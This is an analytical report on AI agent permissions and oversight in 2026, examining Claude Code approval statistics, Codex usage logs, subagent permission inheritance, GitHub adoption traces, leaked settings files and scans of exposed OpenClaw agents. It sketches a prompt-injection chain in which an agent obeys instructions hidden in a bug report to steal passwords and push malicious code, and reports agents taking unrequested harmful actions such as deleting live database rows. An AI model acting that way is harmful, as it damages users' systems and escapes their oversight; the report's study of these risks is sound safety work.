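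The 73 per cent figure is best read as a maximum. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, this could happen when an agent was moderating a message from a user who was not directing it. If the checks hold across the sample, at least about 27 per cent of the calls had no person involved. Anthropic also treats the 80 per cent figure as a maximum for direct human oversight.

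The estimate that 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible could be too high or too low. Claude had access to each call and its context, but not to what happened next in the customer's systems. An email that looked final may have waited in a queue for review, and a financial trade may have been a simulation. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls, including attempts to steal credentials, were security evaluations.

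Humans were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic sampled calls, not agents, so an agent that makes 500 file edits has 500 times as many chances to appear as one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. The figures describe one period, so nobody can use them to calculate how fast permissions were changing.

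### Prompts, plans and saved rules in August 2026

Anthropic released new statistics on 7 August, in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. They count different things:

| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | permission prompts in Claude Code |
| 39% rejected | plans that Claude presented for approval |
| 49.5% had created a shell allow rule by hand | active command-line users in June 2026 |
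| 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | users |
| 25% started in bypass mode | interactive sessions |

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, since the same users often reject plans. The contrast does show that people engage with some requests. But a plan describes Claude's approach to a whole task, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, whereas a careful developer has little reason to refuse a prompt to run the project's tests. Anthropic itself says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Since careful and careless users would both have high approval rates, Anthropic also ran an experiment that presented 1,053 paid testers with planted dangerous commands.

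The approval rate also leaves out every action that bypass mode or a broad allow rule let through without a prompt. Those actions matter more for exposure than whether the rate is 95 or 97 per cent.

The 62 per cent includes anyone who has ever taken either step, so a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as one who uses bypass mode every day. The 25 per cent is a share of sessions, so heavy users affect it more. It is not evidence of a fall from February's 40 per cent, which was the share of the most experienced users' sessions that had no manual approval.

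In March, Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93 per cent. If that rate were comparable with August's, rejections would have fallen from 7 to 3 per cent in about five months. But Anthropic gave no sample or period for the March figure and did not say whether it counted prompts in the same way in August. A small difference in counting could explain the gap. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so if one in nine of the dialogues in the March figure had been plans, the approval rate would have been 93 per cent even if users had behaved as they did in August.

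The mix of developers who still saw prompts had probably changed too. Some developers moved to auto mode after March, and others saved rules for their most routine commands. Removing commands that a developer always approves should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, while losing the most cautious developers would raise it. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent therefore does not measure a change in how carefully people review.

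Anthropic has an interest in how these figures look because it sells Claude Code and because low attention to prompts supports its decision to replace them with a classifier. In the same announcement, it credits auto mode with about 25 per cent more pull requests among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it. Only Anthropic can examine the full logs, so outsiders must rely on the figures it chooses to publish. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to ask for samples and definitions.

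### Growth of five points every five weeks

Anthropic gives only one growth rate for permissions. It reports that 49.5 per cent of users have a hand-made shell rule and says "that share is growing roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks". It is not entirely clear which share this means, because the same sentence also says that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The growth rate most naturally refers to the 49.5 per cent, since the other two figures are in an aside between dashes.

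It could also refer to the users with very broad rules. If the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users, 48 per cent of active users have a broad rule, which is nearly the same as the 49.5 per cent who have any rule. If they are shares of the users with rules, only about 24 per cent of active users have a broad one, and five more points in five weeks would increase that group by about a fifth.

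On the natural reading, if the share of active users with a rule kept growing in a straight line from June 2026, it would reach 100 per cent by about June 2027. Growth has to slow before then, because the developers without a rule are increasingly those who don't want or need one, including people who always use bypass mode. If about a tenth of the users without a rule create one every five weeks, which matches the current pace, the share would be about 83 per cent after a year, with smaller gains each month.

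Part of the growth may come from saved rules building up. A rule stays in place until someone deletes it, so a group of users will accumulate rules over time even if no one becomes more permissive. New users lower the share. Anthropic does not say over what period it measured the growth, so these effects are hard to separate.

The August default also makes the pace in June a poor guide to the months that followed. Developers in auto mode see far fewer prompts, so they have less reason to save a rule, and Claude Code suspends the broadest rules while auto mode is on.

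### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and on a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent under auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

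This comparison measures outcomes, which the approval rates do not, and the difference is large. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two modes differently. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share would be 6.3 per cent. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because attempts that the classifier had blocked also looked suspicious, the share would be 2.4 per cent. Auto mode would look much safer even though the amount of harm was the same. The bias could also favour manual mode, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged each mode.

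Auto mode was also optional in May and June, so the users who chose it may have had different tasks, projects or levels of experience from those who didn't. Some users may have followed advice to keep sensitive production work under manual approval, which would make the manual sessions more dangerous to begin with. But auto mode sessions may have run longer and given the agent more chances to cause harm, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

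Many users in the "manual approval" group also had rules that let shell commands or Python scripts run without asking, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt. The 6.3 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how well people do when they read each request. To measure that, Anthropic would need to separate the actions people approved from those their rules allowed, and compare randomly chosen sessions from users doing similar work.

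## What Codex's usage logs show about long and parallel runs

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026) uses OpenAI's Codex data to report how many agents one person runs at once and how many hours those agents work in a day. Anthropic's logs contain little information about either. The Codex figures describe scale but leave out permission modes, so information about the rules that govern parallel agents has to come from product documentation.

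### Threads, subagents and plugins

A Codex user can run agents in parallel by opening several threads. Each thread is a separate conversation with its own agent and a largely independent workspace. One agent can fix failing tests while a second updates the documentation and a third investigates a customer complaint. The user checks on the threads in turn and answers any questions the agents have.

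A user can also give one agent a task and have it divide the work among subagents. In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, the user asks Codex to review a pull request on six points, including security, bugs and maintainability, with one subagent for each. The six work at the same time, and the main agent combines their findings once all have finished. Using subagents keeps test logs and search results out of the main conversation, where they can make a long session less reliable. In a second page also titled *Subagents*, OpenAI recommends parallel agents mainly for work such as exploring code and running tests, because agents that edit the same code at once can create conflicts.

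One instruction from a user can start many agents. In mid-June, Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them. By default it kept at most six agent threads open at once, and subagents could not start further subagents. Later that month, Vaughan's (2026) blog post *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* reported a new optional mode in which Codex may start subagents without being asked. Claude Code already does this when a task matches a subagent's description. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, by late November Claude Code allowed 20 subagents at once and three layers of nesting by default, with no limit on the total over a session.

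Codex users can also install plugins, which can combine skills with connections to other apps and settings for MCP servers. A plugin that connects Codex to a company's documents changes what the agent can access, unlike a skill that contains a team's writing guide.

### How a subagent gets its permissions

A Codex subagent starts with the sandbox of the session that launched it. Users can define custom subagents with tighter limits, such as a code reviewer that may only read files. But Codex passes on any permission choices the user made during the session, and these override the custom definition. For example, if the user switched on bypass mode for the main agent, the read-only reviewer also gets bypass mode.

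Claude Code's subagents inherit auto mode or bypass mode from the main agent, even if their own definitions specify another mode. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that subagents may have different instructions and "less constrained behavior" than the main agent, so bypass mode can be riskier in a subagent than in the main agent. When the main agent uses manual approval, a subagent can have its own mode, so it may run in auto mode while the main agent still asks for approval. Since version 2.1.267, however, a subagent can use bypass mode only if the main session does.

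The permission mode controls only the subagent's autonomy. Claude Code users can narrow the subagent's access by leaving tools out of its definition, so a subagent with only file-reading tools cannot run shell commands even in bypass mode. They can also use the definition to widen access by connecting the subagent to an MCP server that the main agent doesn't have.

When several subagents need approval, all their requests go to the same user. Codex labels each request with the thread it came from and lets the user open that thread before answering. Claude Code shows the requests in the main session, each with the name of the subagent that made it. If the user gives an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to every agent, including the main one, so she may allow a kind of command for all of them when she meant to allow it for only one subagent. In a Codex run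 where nobody can answer, the action fails and the main agent receives the error.

Injected instructions can also reach the main agent through a subagent, which may repeat text from a hostile web page in its report. Claude Code scans these reports and flags text that imitates its own system messages or mentions bypass settings, but it doesn't remove the text or judge whether it is malicious. The main agent's next tool calls still go through the session's permission checks, which block very little in bypass mode.

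### Who was using Codex by June 2026

Johnston and colleagues divided users into three groups: individuals on personal plans, from Free to Pro; organisational users on Business or Enterprise plans; and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages.

Codex's weekly active users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports over 5 million in early June, more than six times as many as when the desktop app launched in February. Wider availability probably explains part of the growth, since OpenAI opened Codex to its Free and Go plans around the time of that launch.

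Codex had still reached only a small share of OpenAI's customers. The table's first two rows cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex, and the other rows cover only Codex users. Output tokens are the units of text the models produce.

| Measure, June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
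| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Invoked a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Never ran agents in parallel that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Codex's share of tokens is much larger than its share of users because the people who adopt it use it heavily. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all output tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8 per cent of their output tokens from it, an average that includes many who did not use it at all. Agents can therefore seem much more widespread when measured by tokens than by users.

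Neither measure is a count of actions. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns used at least one external tool, so about four in ten used none. Some people also use tools in ChatGPT without ever opening Codex, and 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns used one.

Codex's user numbers grew fastest among people who are not developers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisational users, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Both groups were very small at the start, and OpenAI estimated in June that knowledge workers made up about 20 per cent of Codex users. People who are not developers may find it harder to judge a request to run a shell command, although the study did not test this.

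### Larger tasks and more skills

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long the tasks that users gave Codex would take an experienced person. They randomly sampled 0.1 per cent of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent.

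A user counts towards these shares after one long request in a month, so the shares also rise when people send more requests. Suppose that eight-hour tasks stay at one request in a hundred. Someone who sends two requests in a month has a 2 per cent chance of including at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26 per cent chance. Heavier use alone could produce a rise as large as the reported one. The figures show that many more people had given Codex at least one large job, but not how much the typical request grew.

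The estimates came from gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that was given the conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work a person would need. To check it, the researchers gave it 1,000 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, which suggests it can distinguish simple tasks from hard ones. It generally predicted longer times than those solvers needed, perhaps because they are unusually fast. Codeforces contests usually last only a few hours, so the test only weakly supports estimates for day-long tasks. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

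The model also rated requests whether or not Codex completed them, so a request to build a complete application may count as several days of human work even if the result is useless. The eight hours refer to how long the work would take a person, not how long Codex ran.

The share of weekly active Codex users who had used at least one skill in the past week also rose, from 5.4 per cent on 1 March to 26.6 per cent on 11 June. Most of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills, meaning those that OpenAI doesn't distribute. This shows that more users were handing over repeated routines, but the effect on their agents' access depends on the skills. The total includes preinstalled skills such as image generation. The custom category would include both a team's own reporting template and a package downloaded from a stranger, but only the downloaded package exposes the user to the malicious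 skills that security researchers worry about.

### Parallel agents and running time

In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, and most of the rest never had more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6 per cent of users had five or more working at once at some point that week.

Johnston and colleagues counted agents as parallel when their turns ran in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They recorded each user's peak, so an employee who ran five agents for one minute on Monday counts the same as one who ran five all week. Codex also gives each subagent its own thread, so some overlaps may come from a single request that Codex split up. OpenAI may be right that users were "increasingly running multiple Codex tasks in parallel", as it said in early June, but one week of data cannot show how fast the practice was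 spreading.

The researchers added up the running time of all the turns each person started in a day. The median OpenAI employee using Codex on 11 June had 2.5 agent-hours, which could be one agent working for two and a half hours or five working for half an hour each. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 agent-hours, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock or nine running through an eight-hour working day. Anthropic's turn lengths for Claude Code are much shorter because each covers a single turn.

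The 99th percentile at OpenAI had risen by nearly 88 per cent since 7 April, which implies it was about 38 hours a day on that date. Lower percentiles grew proportionally faster. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by about 50 per cent among individual users and 25 per cent among organisational users, from much lower levels. The median outside user still ran Codex only occasionally during the day.

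Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses as running time. They removed longer gaps, which often meant that Codex was waiting for the user, but a 20-minute wait for someone to approve a command would still count. The totals may therefore overstate how long agents worked alone in interactive sessions. They also leave out much of the work that nobody supervised, because the researchers excluded non-interactive runs, such as those in batch scripts, where a person is least likely to be watching.

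### Will other companies follow OpenAI?

Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's workforce as a preview of how other organisations may use agents once they face few barriers. They note that outside organisations in mid-2026 resembled OpenAI in the second half of 2025, when its engineers had adopted Codex but its other departments lagged. Those departments then caught up. In functions such as law and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from roughly 20 to 75 per cent within a month in spring 2026.

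The workforce result at OpenAI shows how fast a company can change when it wants to. But OpenAI ran training sessions and regular feedback loops to get its staff to use Codex, and it didn't limit their usage. Other companies have to pay for their usage, and many have stricter rules about what software may access their data. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) calls the workforce result the most dramatic in the study and the least generalisable. The researchers also say that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organisation today. The figures from outside OpenAI are a better guide to present exposure, and they show a widening gap between a small group of heavy users and the majority, who run one agent at a time.

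Like Anthropic, OpenAI had a stake in the results because it sells the product it is measuring, and it also controls the logs. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, worked on the study as paid contractors. OpenAI's role matters most for measures that depend on judgement, such as task length, and less for simple counts of users.

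### What longer runs mean for permissions

The study does not report how many users chose manual approval, Auto-review or Full Access. Running time and turn length measure the scale of use, not the agents' permissions, so 71 agent-hours in a day could come from agents that can only read files or from agents that can do anything on the computer.

Long runs don't require unusually broad permissions. Most actions in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot stayed within Codex's ordinary sandbox, so an agent could work for hours and stop only when it needed something outside it, such as network access.

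At the snapshot's rate, one action in 14 needs approval, and a person running nine agents would receive requests from all nine. They would have a strong reason to let a model review the requests or to turn approval off, so the heaviest users have probably loosened their settings more than most. This is a guess, and testing it would require running times broken down by permission mode.

Longer running times increase the risk of a mistake even if nobody changes a setting. At a hypothetical rate of one destructive mistake per 10,000 hours of agent work, a person running 2.5 agent-hours a day would see one about every 11 years, and a person running 71 would see one about every 20 weeks. Broader permissions could make mistakes more frequent or more damaging, and the extra hours would multiply that larger risk.

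## What public code repositories show about adoption and settings

Anyone can search the public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, whereas outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs. Coding agents leave traces on GitHub, and researchers use these to estimate how many projects have adopted agents. Some developers have also published the files that list what their agents may do without asking.

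### How researchers detect an agent

When Claude Code saves a change in git (a commit), it normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Codex often opens pull requests from branches whose names begin with `codex/`. Either agent may also leave a file of instructions for agents in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, listed such traces for dozens of agents and searched GitHub for them in October 2025. They found about 2.7 million matches for Claude's co-author address and 2.1 million for Codex's branch names.

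A search for one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares its count of commits with another team's count of pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Codex's work often arrives through "squash" merges, which combine several commits into one and erase the agent's name. A search for Claude's own account found only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits, because most listed a developer as the author and mentioned Claude in the message.

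Developers can also hide the traces, for example by turning off the co-author line in Claude Code's settings. Robbes and colleagues found no agent commits in more than 40 per cent of the projects that had some other sign of an agent. About a fifth of projects with agent files kept all of them out of the public repository by naming them in `.gitignore`, a list of files that git should not upload. Researchers can still count these projects because the list is public. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that 7.5 per cent of projects with instructions on commit messages prohibit crediting an AI, roughly twice the share that require it.

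None of these traces shows how closely a developer supervised the agent. A commit that credits Claude looks the same whether she approved every command or used bypass mode. Adoption studies therefore measure how widely agents have spread, not how much access or autonomy they have.

### How many projects use agents

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22.20 to 28.66 per cent had adopted one by 21 February 2026. The sample leaves out small and little-used projects, since each needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

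The lower estimate counts only projects with visible traces of agents. Agent files appeared in 12.08 per cent of the sample, and agent commits appeared in 11.51 per cent of the rest. The higher estimate adds adopters whose agent commits could not be detected. Only about six in ten projects with agent files also had detectable agent commits, and the higher estimate assumes the same rate for adopters without agent files. Nobody knows whether that assumption is correct.

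The same team had estimated adoption at 15 to 19 per cent in October 2025. When they repeated the analysis in early April 2026, the range was 26.46 to 32.89 per cent. The lower estimate had risen by about four percentage points in the six weeks since the February analysis. This is good evidence that adoption was spreading quickly, because the projects and the method were nearly the same both times. But a project counts as an adopter if it has a single agent commit since January 2025, even if the team tried Claude Code once and gave it up, so the estimate can rise much more easily than it can fall.

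Adoption was far higher in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 71.83 to 76.15 per cent of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 used agents. To be included, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent, so the sample probably overrepresents agent users. Many of the projects were also tools for AI agents, and developers of such tools are unusually likely to use agents themselves. The result is strong evidence about busy new projects but weak evidence about new repositories in general.

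Undetected agent work, however, can make estimates of adoption too low. In the older projects, the median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines of code, but in the new ones it added 29. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits.

Popular projects have adopted agents too. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 26.3 per cent. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6 per cent. He counted only these files, so he missed projects where agents appear only in the commits.

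### The rise from 1.6 to 6.7 per cent

Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other sites. They report that commits attributed to AI agents rose from 1.6 per cent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026.

These percentages cover only the 315,426 projects in the archive, after most copies were removed, that had at least one AI-attributed commit between December and April. Projects with no detected agent commits are excluded, so agents' detected share of all open-source work was lower than 6.7 per cent. However, Codex barely shows up in a count of commits, so the true share within these projects was probably higher.

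The rise in agents' share of commits could come from more projects using agents, heavier use in projects that already had them, or both. Suppose all the projects are equally active and agents write 8 per cent of the commits in each project that uses them. If 20 per cent of the projects used agents by December and 84 per cent by March, the overall share would rise from 1.6 to 6.7 per cent without heavier use in any project. The figures therefore show that agent use grew rapidly across this group of projects, but not that developers who already used agents were handing over more of their work.

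### Rules in 18,470 settings files

Claude Code saves a developer's own rules for a project in `settings.local.json`. Developers usually keep this file off GitHub because it is meant only for their computer. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 different copies that people had published anyway and reported the results in January, before auto mode existed.

| What the file contains | Share of files |
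|---|---|
| Allows any `find` command, which searches for files | 29.0% |
| Allows any `rm` command, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| Allows any `curl` command, which makes web requests | 21.3% |
| Allows any `git push` | 19.7% |
| Allows any Python script | 14.5% |
| Allows any JavaScript program run with Node | 14.4% |
| Allows the agent to start a shell and run any command in it | 2.6% |
| Has at least one deny rule | 1.1% |

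Many of these rules probably began as saved answers to permission prompts. UpGuard notes that the rule Claude Code suggests can cover a command with any arguments, so someone who only wanted to fetch one web page may allow requests to any web address.

If one settings file allows `curl`, Python and `git push`, an agent that follows instructions hidden in a bug report could download a program from the attacker's server, run it with the developer's access, and send back any passwords it finds. It could then push malicious code to the project, and colleagues who download the update might run that code on their own machines. In the right conditions, the attack could spread from project to project, as the Shai-Hulud worm did among open-source developers in 2025.

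No person would have to approve any of these steps, and the Python rule alone would allow all of them. UpGuard doesn't report what share of files have all three rules, but it can't be more than the 14.5 per cent that have the Python rule.

### Do one in five developers grant unrestricted access?

The following month, UpGuard's press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) based a claim about developers in general on these counts, but the data do not support it.

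The counts closest to one in five are for permission to delete files, make web requests and push code. Each of these is serious, but none gives an agent unrestricted access. For example, an agent allowed to run any `rm` command can destroy a day's work, but it still has to ask before sending a file to a stranger.

The rules for Python, Node and the shell each let the agent run code of its choice. The share of files with at least one of these rules could be from 14.5 per cent, if the rules overlap as much as possible, to 31.5 per cent, if no file has more than one. One in five files could therefore let an agent run arbitrary code, but UpGuard did not publish that figure. These agents may have run inside a container, which would limit what the code could reach.

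The press release also warns of "YOLO mode", or bypass mode, but an allow rule for one command does not turn this mode on. By August 2026, Claude Code ignored any attempt to turn it on from a project's settings files, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so searching these files can't show how many people use it.

UpGuard also treats each file as a developer, describing the 4,101 files that allow any `rm` command as 4,101 users. But the settings belong to a project, so someone who publishes ten projects can contribute ten files. Counting files can also make a habit look rarer than it is. If a developer has a Python rule in one of her ten projects, only one of the ten files she adds to UpGuard's count has the rule. In Anthropic's logs, where such rules are much more common, she would count as a user who has one.

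The sample is also unusual because most developers don't publish these files. Some probably published them on purpose, since the files don't normally contain passwords. Others seem not to have checked the contents, because UpGuard found 8,341 rules that included a username. Developers who publish a private settings file by accident may also be less careful with permissions, which would make the figures too high for developers as a whole.

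The sample also mostly misses people who never save rules. Some of them read every permission prompt, and others skip the prompts by always using bypass mode. Leaving out both groups could make developers look either more or less permissive than they are.

The low number of deny rules is easier to explain. A developer can create an allow rule by answering a prompt, but she has to add a deny rule on her own initiative. She may also keep deny rules in her personal settings, which apply to all her projects and don't appear in these files. The 1.1 per cent figure is good evidence that few developers set limits for individual projects, but it doesn't show that the rest have no limits at all.

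### Why another study found permissions in only 0.5 per cent of files

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories in June and found explicit permissions in 31 of them, or 0.5 per cent. UpGuard found that broad permissions were common, but most of the difference comes from the kinds of file the two studies examined.

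UpGuard collected only files meant to store permission settings. Madatha included written instructions such as CLAUDE.md, rules for the Cursor code editor, instructions for GitHub Copilot, and everything in Claude Code's `.claude` folder. Most such files tell an agent how to work on a project, such as how to run the tests or format a commit message, and there is no reason for them to list permissions.

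Claude Code doesn't enforce prohibitions written in an instruction file. If CLAUDE.md tells the agent never to run `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, the model usually complies. A deny rule blocks the command even if the model tries to run it. Zarzycki estimates that 77.8 per cent of projects with agent instructions prohibit something, though many of those prohibitions concern matters such as coding style.

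Many written security rules have no equivalent in the settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 CLAUDE.md files and used a model to identify 870 security rules. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of such rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. "Never put customer secrets in logs", for example, requires someone or something to judge what counts as a secret. Developers who want that protection have to rely on the model or build their own check. This is another reason that counting deny rules understates how many developers have tried to limit their agents.

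Madatha's 0.5 per cent is probably also too low for the files he studied. The `.claude` folder can contain settings files, which make up roughly 6 per cent of the Claude files in Khosravani and Mockus's archive. At that rate, Madatha's 5,441 Claude files would include about 300 settings files, but he found permissions in only 28. The comparison is rough, because the archive counts every edited version of a file and some settings files contain no permissions. Still, the gap suggests that his software missed some files with permissions. Madatha calls the software fragile and the result only indicative.

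He contrasts the 0.5 per cent with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, where 33 per cent of files declare permissions. He takes this as support for a tool he built to manage agent configurations. But GitHub Actions has a standard place to declare permissions, which agent instruction files lack, so the contrast reflects the formats more than how careful developers are.

If a project's files don't declare an agent's permissions, the agent follows the developer's own settings or the product's default, so a missing declaration doesn't mean that its permissions are unlimited. When Claude Code's default changed in August, many agents could do more without asking, although nothing in the repositories had changed.

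## What internet scans show about exposed agents and tool servers

Public repositories contain traces of coding agents, but not of the personal agents that people run on their own servers to handle tasks such as email and calendars. Some of these agents accept connections from anyone on the internet, so security companies can find them by scanning. The 2026 scans mostly targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread rapidly early that year, and MCP servers, which provide tools to agents.

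### A personal agent that takes orders by chat

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in late January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then OpenClaw a few days later. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent platforms, reports that the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days of the final renaming and had over 360,000 by late April. Stars measure interest, though, and many people who starred the project may never have installed it.

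*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The owner sends a message from a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A gateway that runs continuously on the owner's machine checks whether the sender may talk to the agent and passes the message on. The agent works through the request much as a coding agent does, and the gateway sends the answer back to the chat. A timer can also start the agent without a message.

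OpenClaw's tools can edit files, search the web, send email and run shell commands. It stores the keys and logins for the services it uses, and owners can add skills from public marketplaces. Someone who installs it on her laptop to tidy her inbox may also give it access to her files and command line. Those permissions are broad even if only she can reach the agent.

### How a local program becomes reachable

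OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the owner can chat with the agent, read old conversations and manage its keys. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the program by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from other machines.

Many owners instead rent a cheap cloud server and open the control panel to the internet. Cruz explains how this happens in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight. During setup, OpenClaw asks whether to listen only on the local machine, on all networks or on a private network. An owner who chooses all networks and then opens the panel from home gets an error, because the browser connection isn't secure. The error message names a setting that allows the connection anyway. With that setting on, OpenClaw no longer checks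 which device is connecting. It still requires a password or token, but accepts one as short as "a".

Other owners put OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that accepts outside connections and forwards them to software on the same machine. Every request then reaches OpenClaw from the local machine. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) relays security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly's warning that OpenClaw approves local connections automatically, so it can treat a stranger who comes through the proxy as the owner. Setting a password or configuring which proxies OpenClaw trusts prevents this.

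Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw is private or public by default. *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* (Techzine) and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) both report that it listens on all networks unless the owner restricts it. They may be describing a different version or way of installing it than other accounts do. The default affects who is responsible for the exposure. Owners would have to choose to expose a program that starts out private, but many may have exposed their agents without knowing it if the program starts out public.

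### Counts from January to March 2026

A scanner sends a request to many internet addresses and records which ones reply like OpenClaw. Cruz's team could check the whole internet in a few hours by trying only port 18789, the numbered channel that OpenClaw normally uses. Censys searched for the control panel's page title. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a third company's scans and a dashboard that the company updates every 15 minutes. At the end of March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave a new count from Censys data and the query that produced it.

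| Date in 2026 | Reported by | What the figure counts | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Cruz | distinct instances seen since 1 January | almost 1,000 |
| 31 January | Censys | pages titled Clawdbot or Moltbot | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | distinct instances seen on the usual port | over 30,000 |
| Early February | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | instances found by page title | 24,034 |
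| Early February | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | instances found by page icon | 40,214 |
| 12 February | Mynavi News | results in the search engine Shodan | 4,765 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu, from SecurityScorecard | internet-facing instances | over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | live instances in Censys data, on four ports | 63,070 |

The number of exposed instances did grow in January. Censys saw it rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Cruz's daily scans found 177 per cent more instances on 28 January than on the day before. Censys may have undercounted, because its query left out pages that already used the name OpenClaw.

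The February growth is harder to judge. SecurityScorecard switched from matching page titles to matching icons as its count rose from 24,034 to 40,214, so some of the additional instances may already have been online. Techzine presents the rise as exposure growing during the investigation. SecurityScorecard attributes the continued rise to adoption, which is plausible for such a new product. But Cruz had found only a little over 30,000 distinct instances in the 13 days to 8 February, so a live population of 135,000 on 12 February would mean extraordinary growth in four days or a very large number of instances on other ports.

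CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 with its own 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent in six weeks, arguing that the two companies' methods are similar enough to compare. But Censys's count nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March. Although both Censys figures come from the same company, they used different queries, so they aren't a clean measure of growth either. Exposure may well have peaked in between, but these figures don't establish that.

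The 31 March count is the latest with a published method. Newer work covers other software. In November, the Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 agent systems, which are tools for breaking into computers rather than personal assistants.

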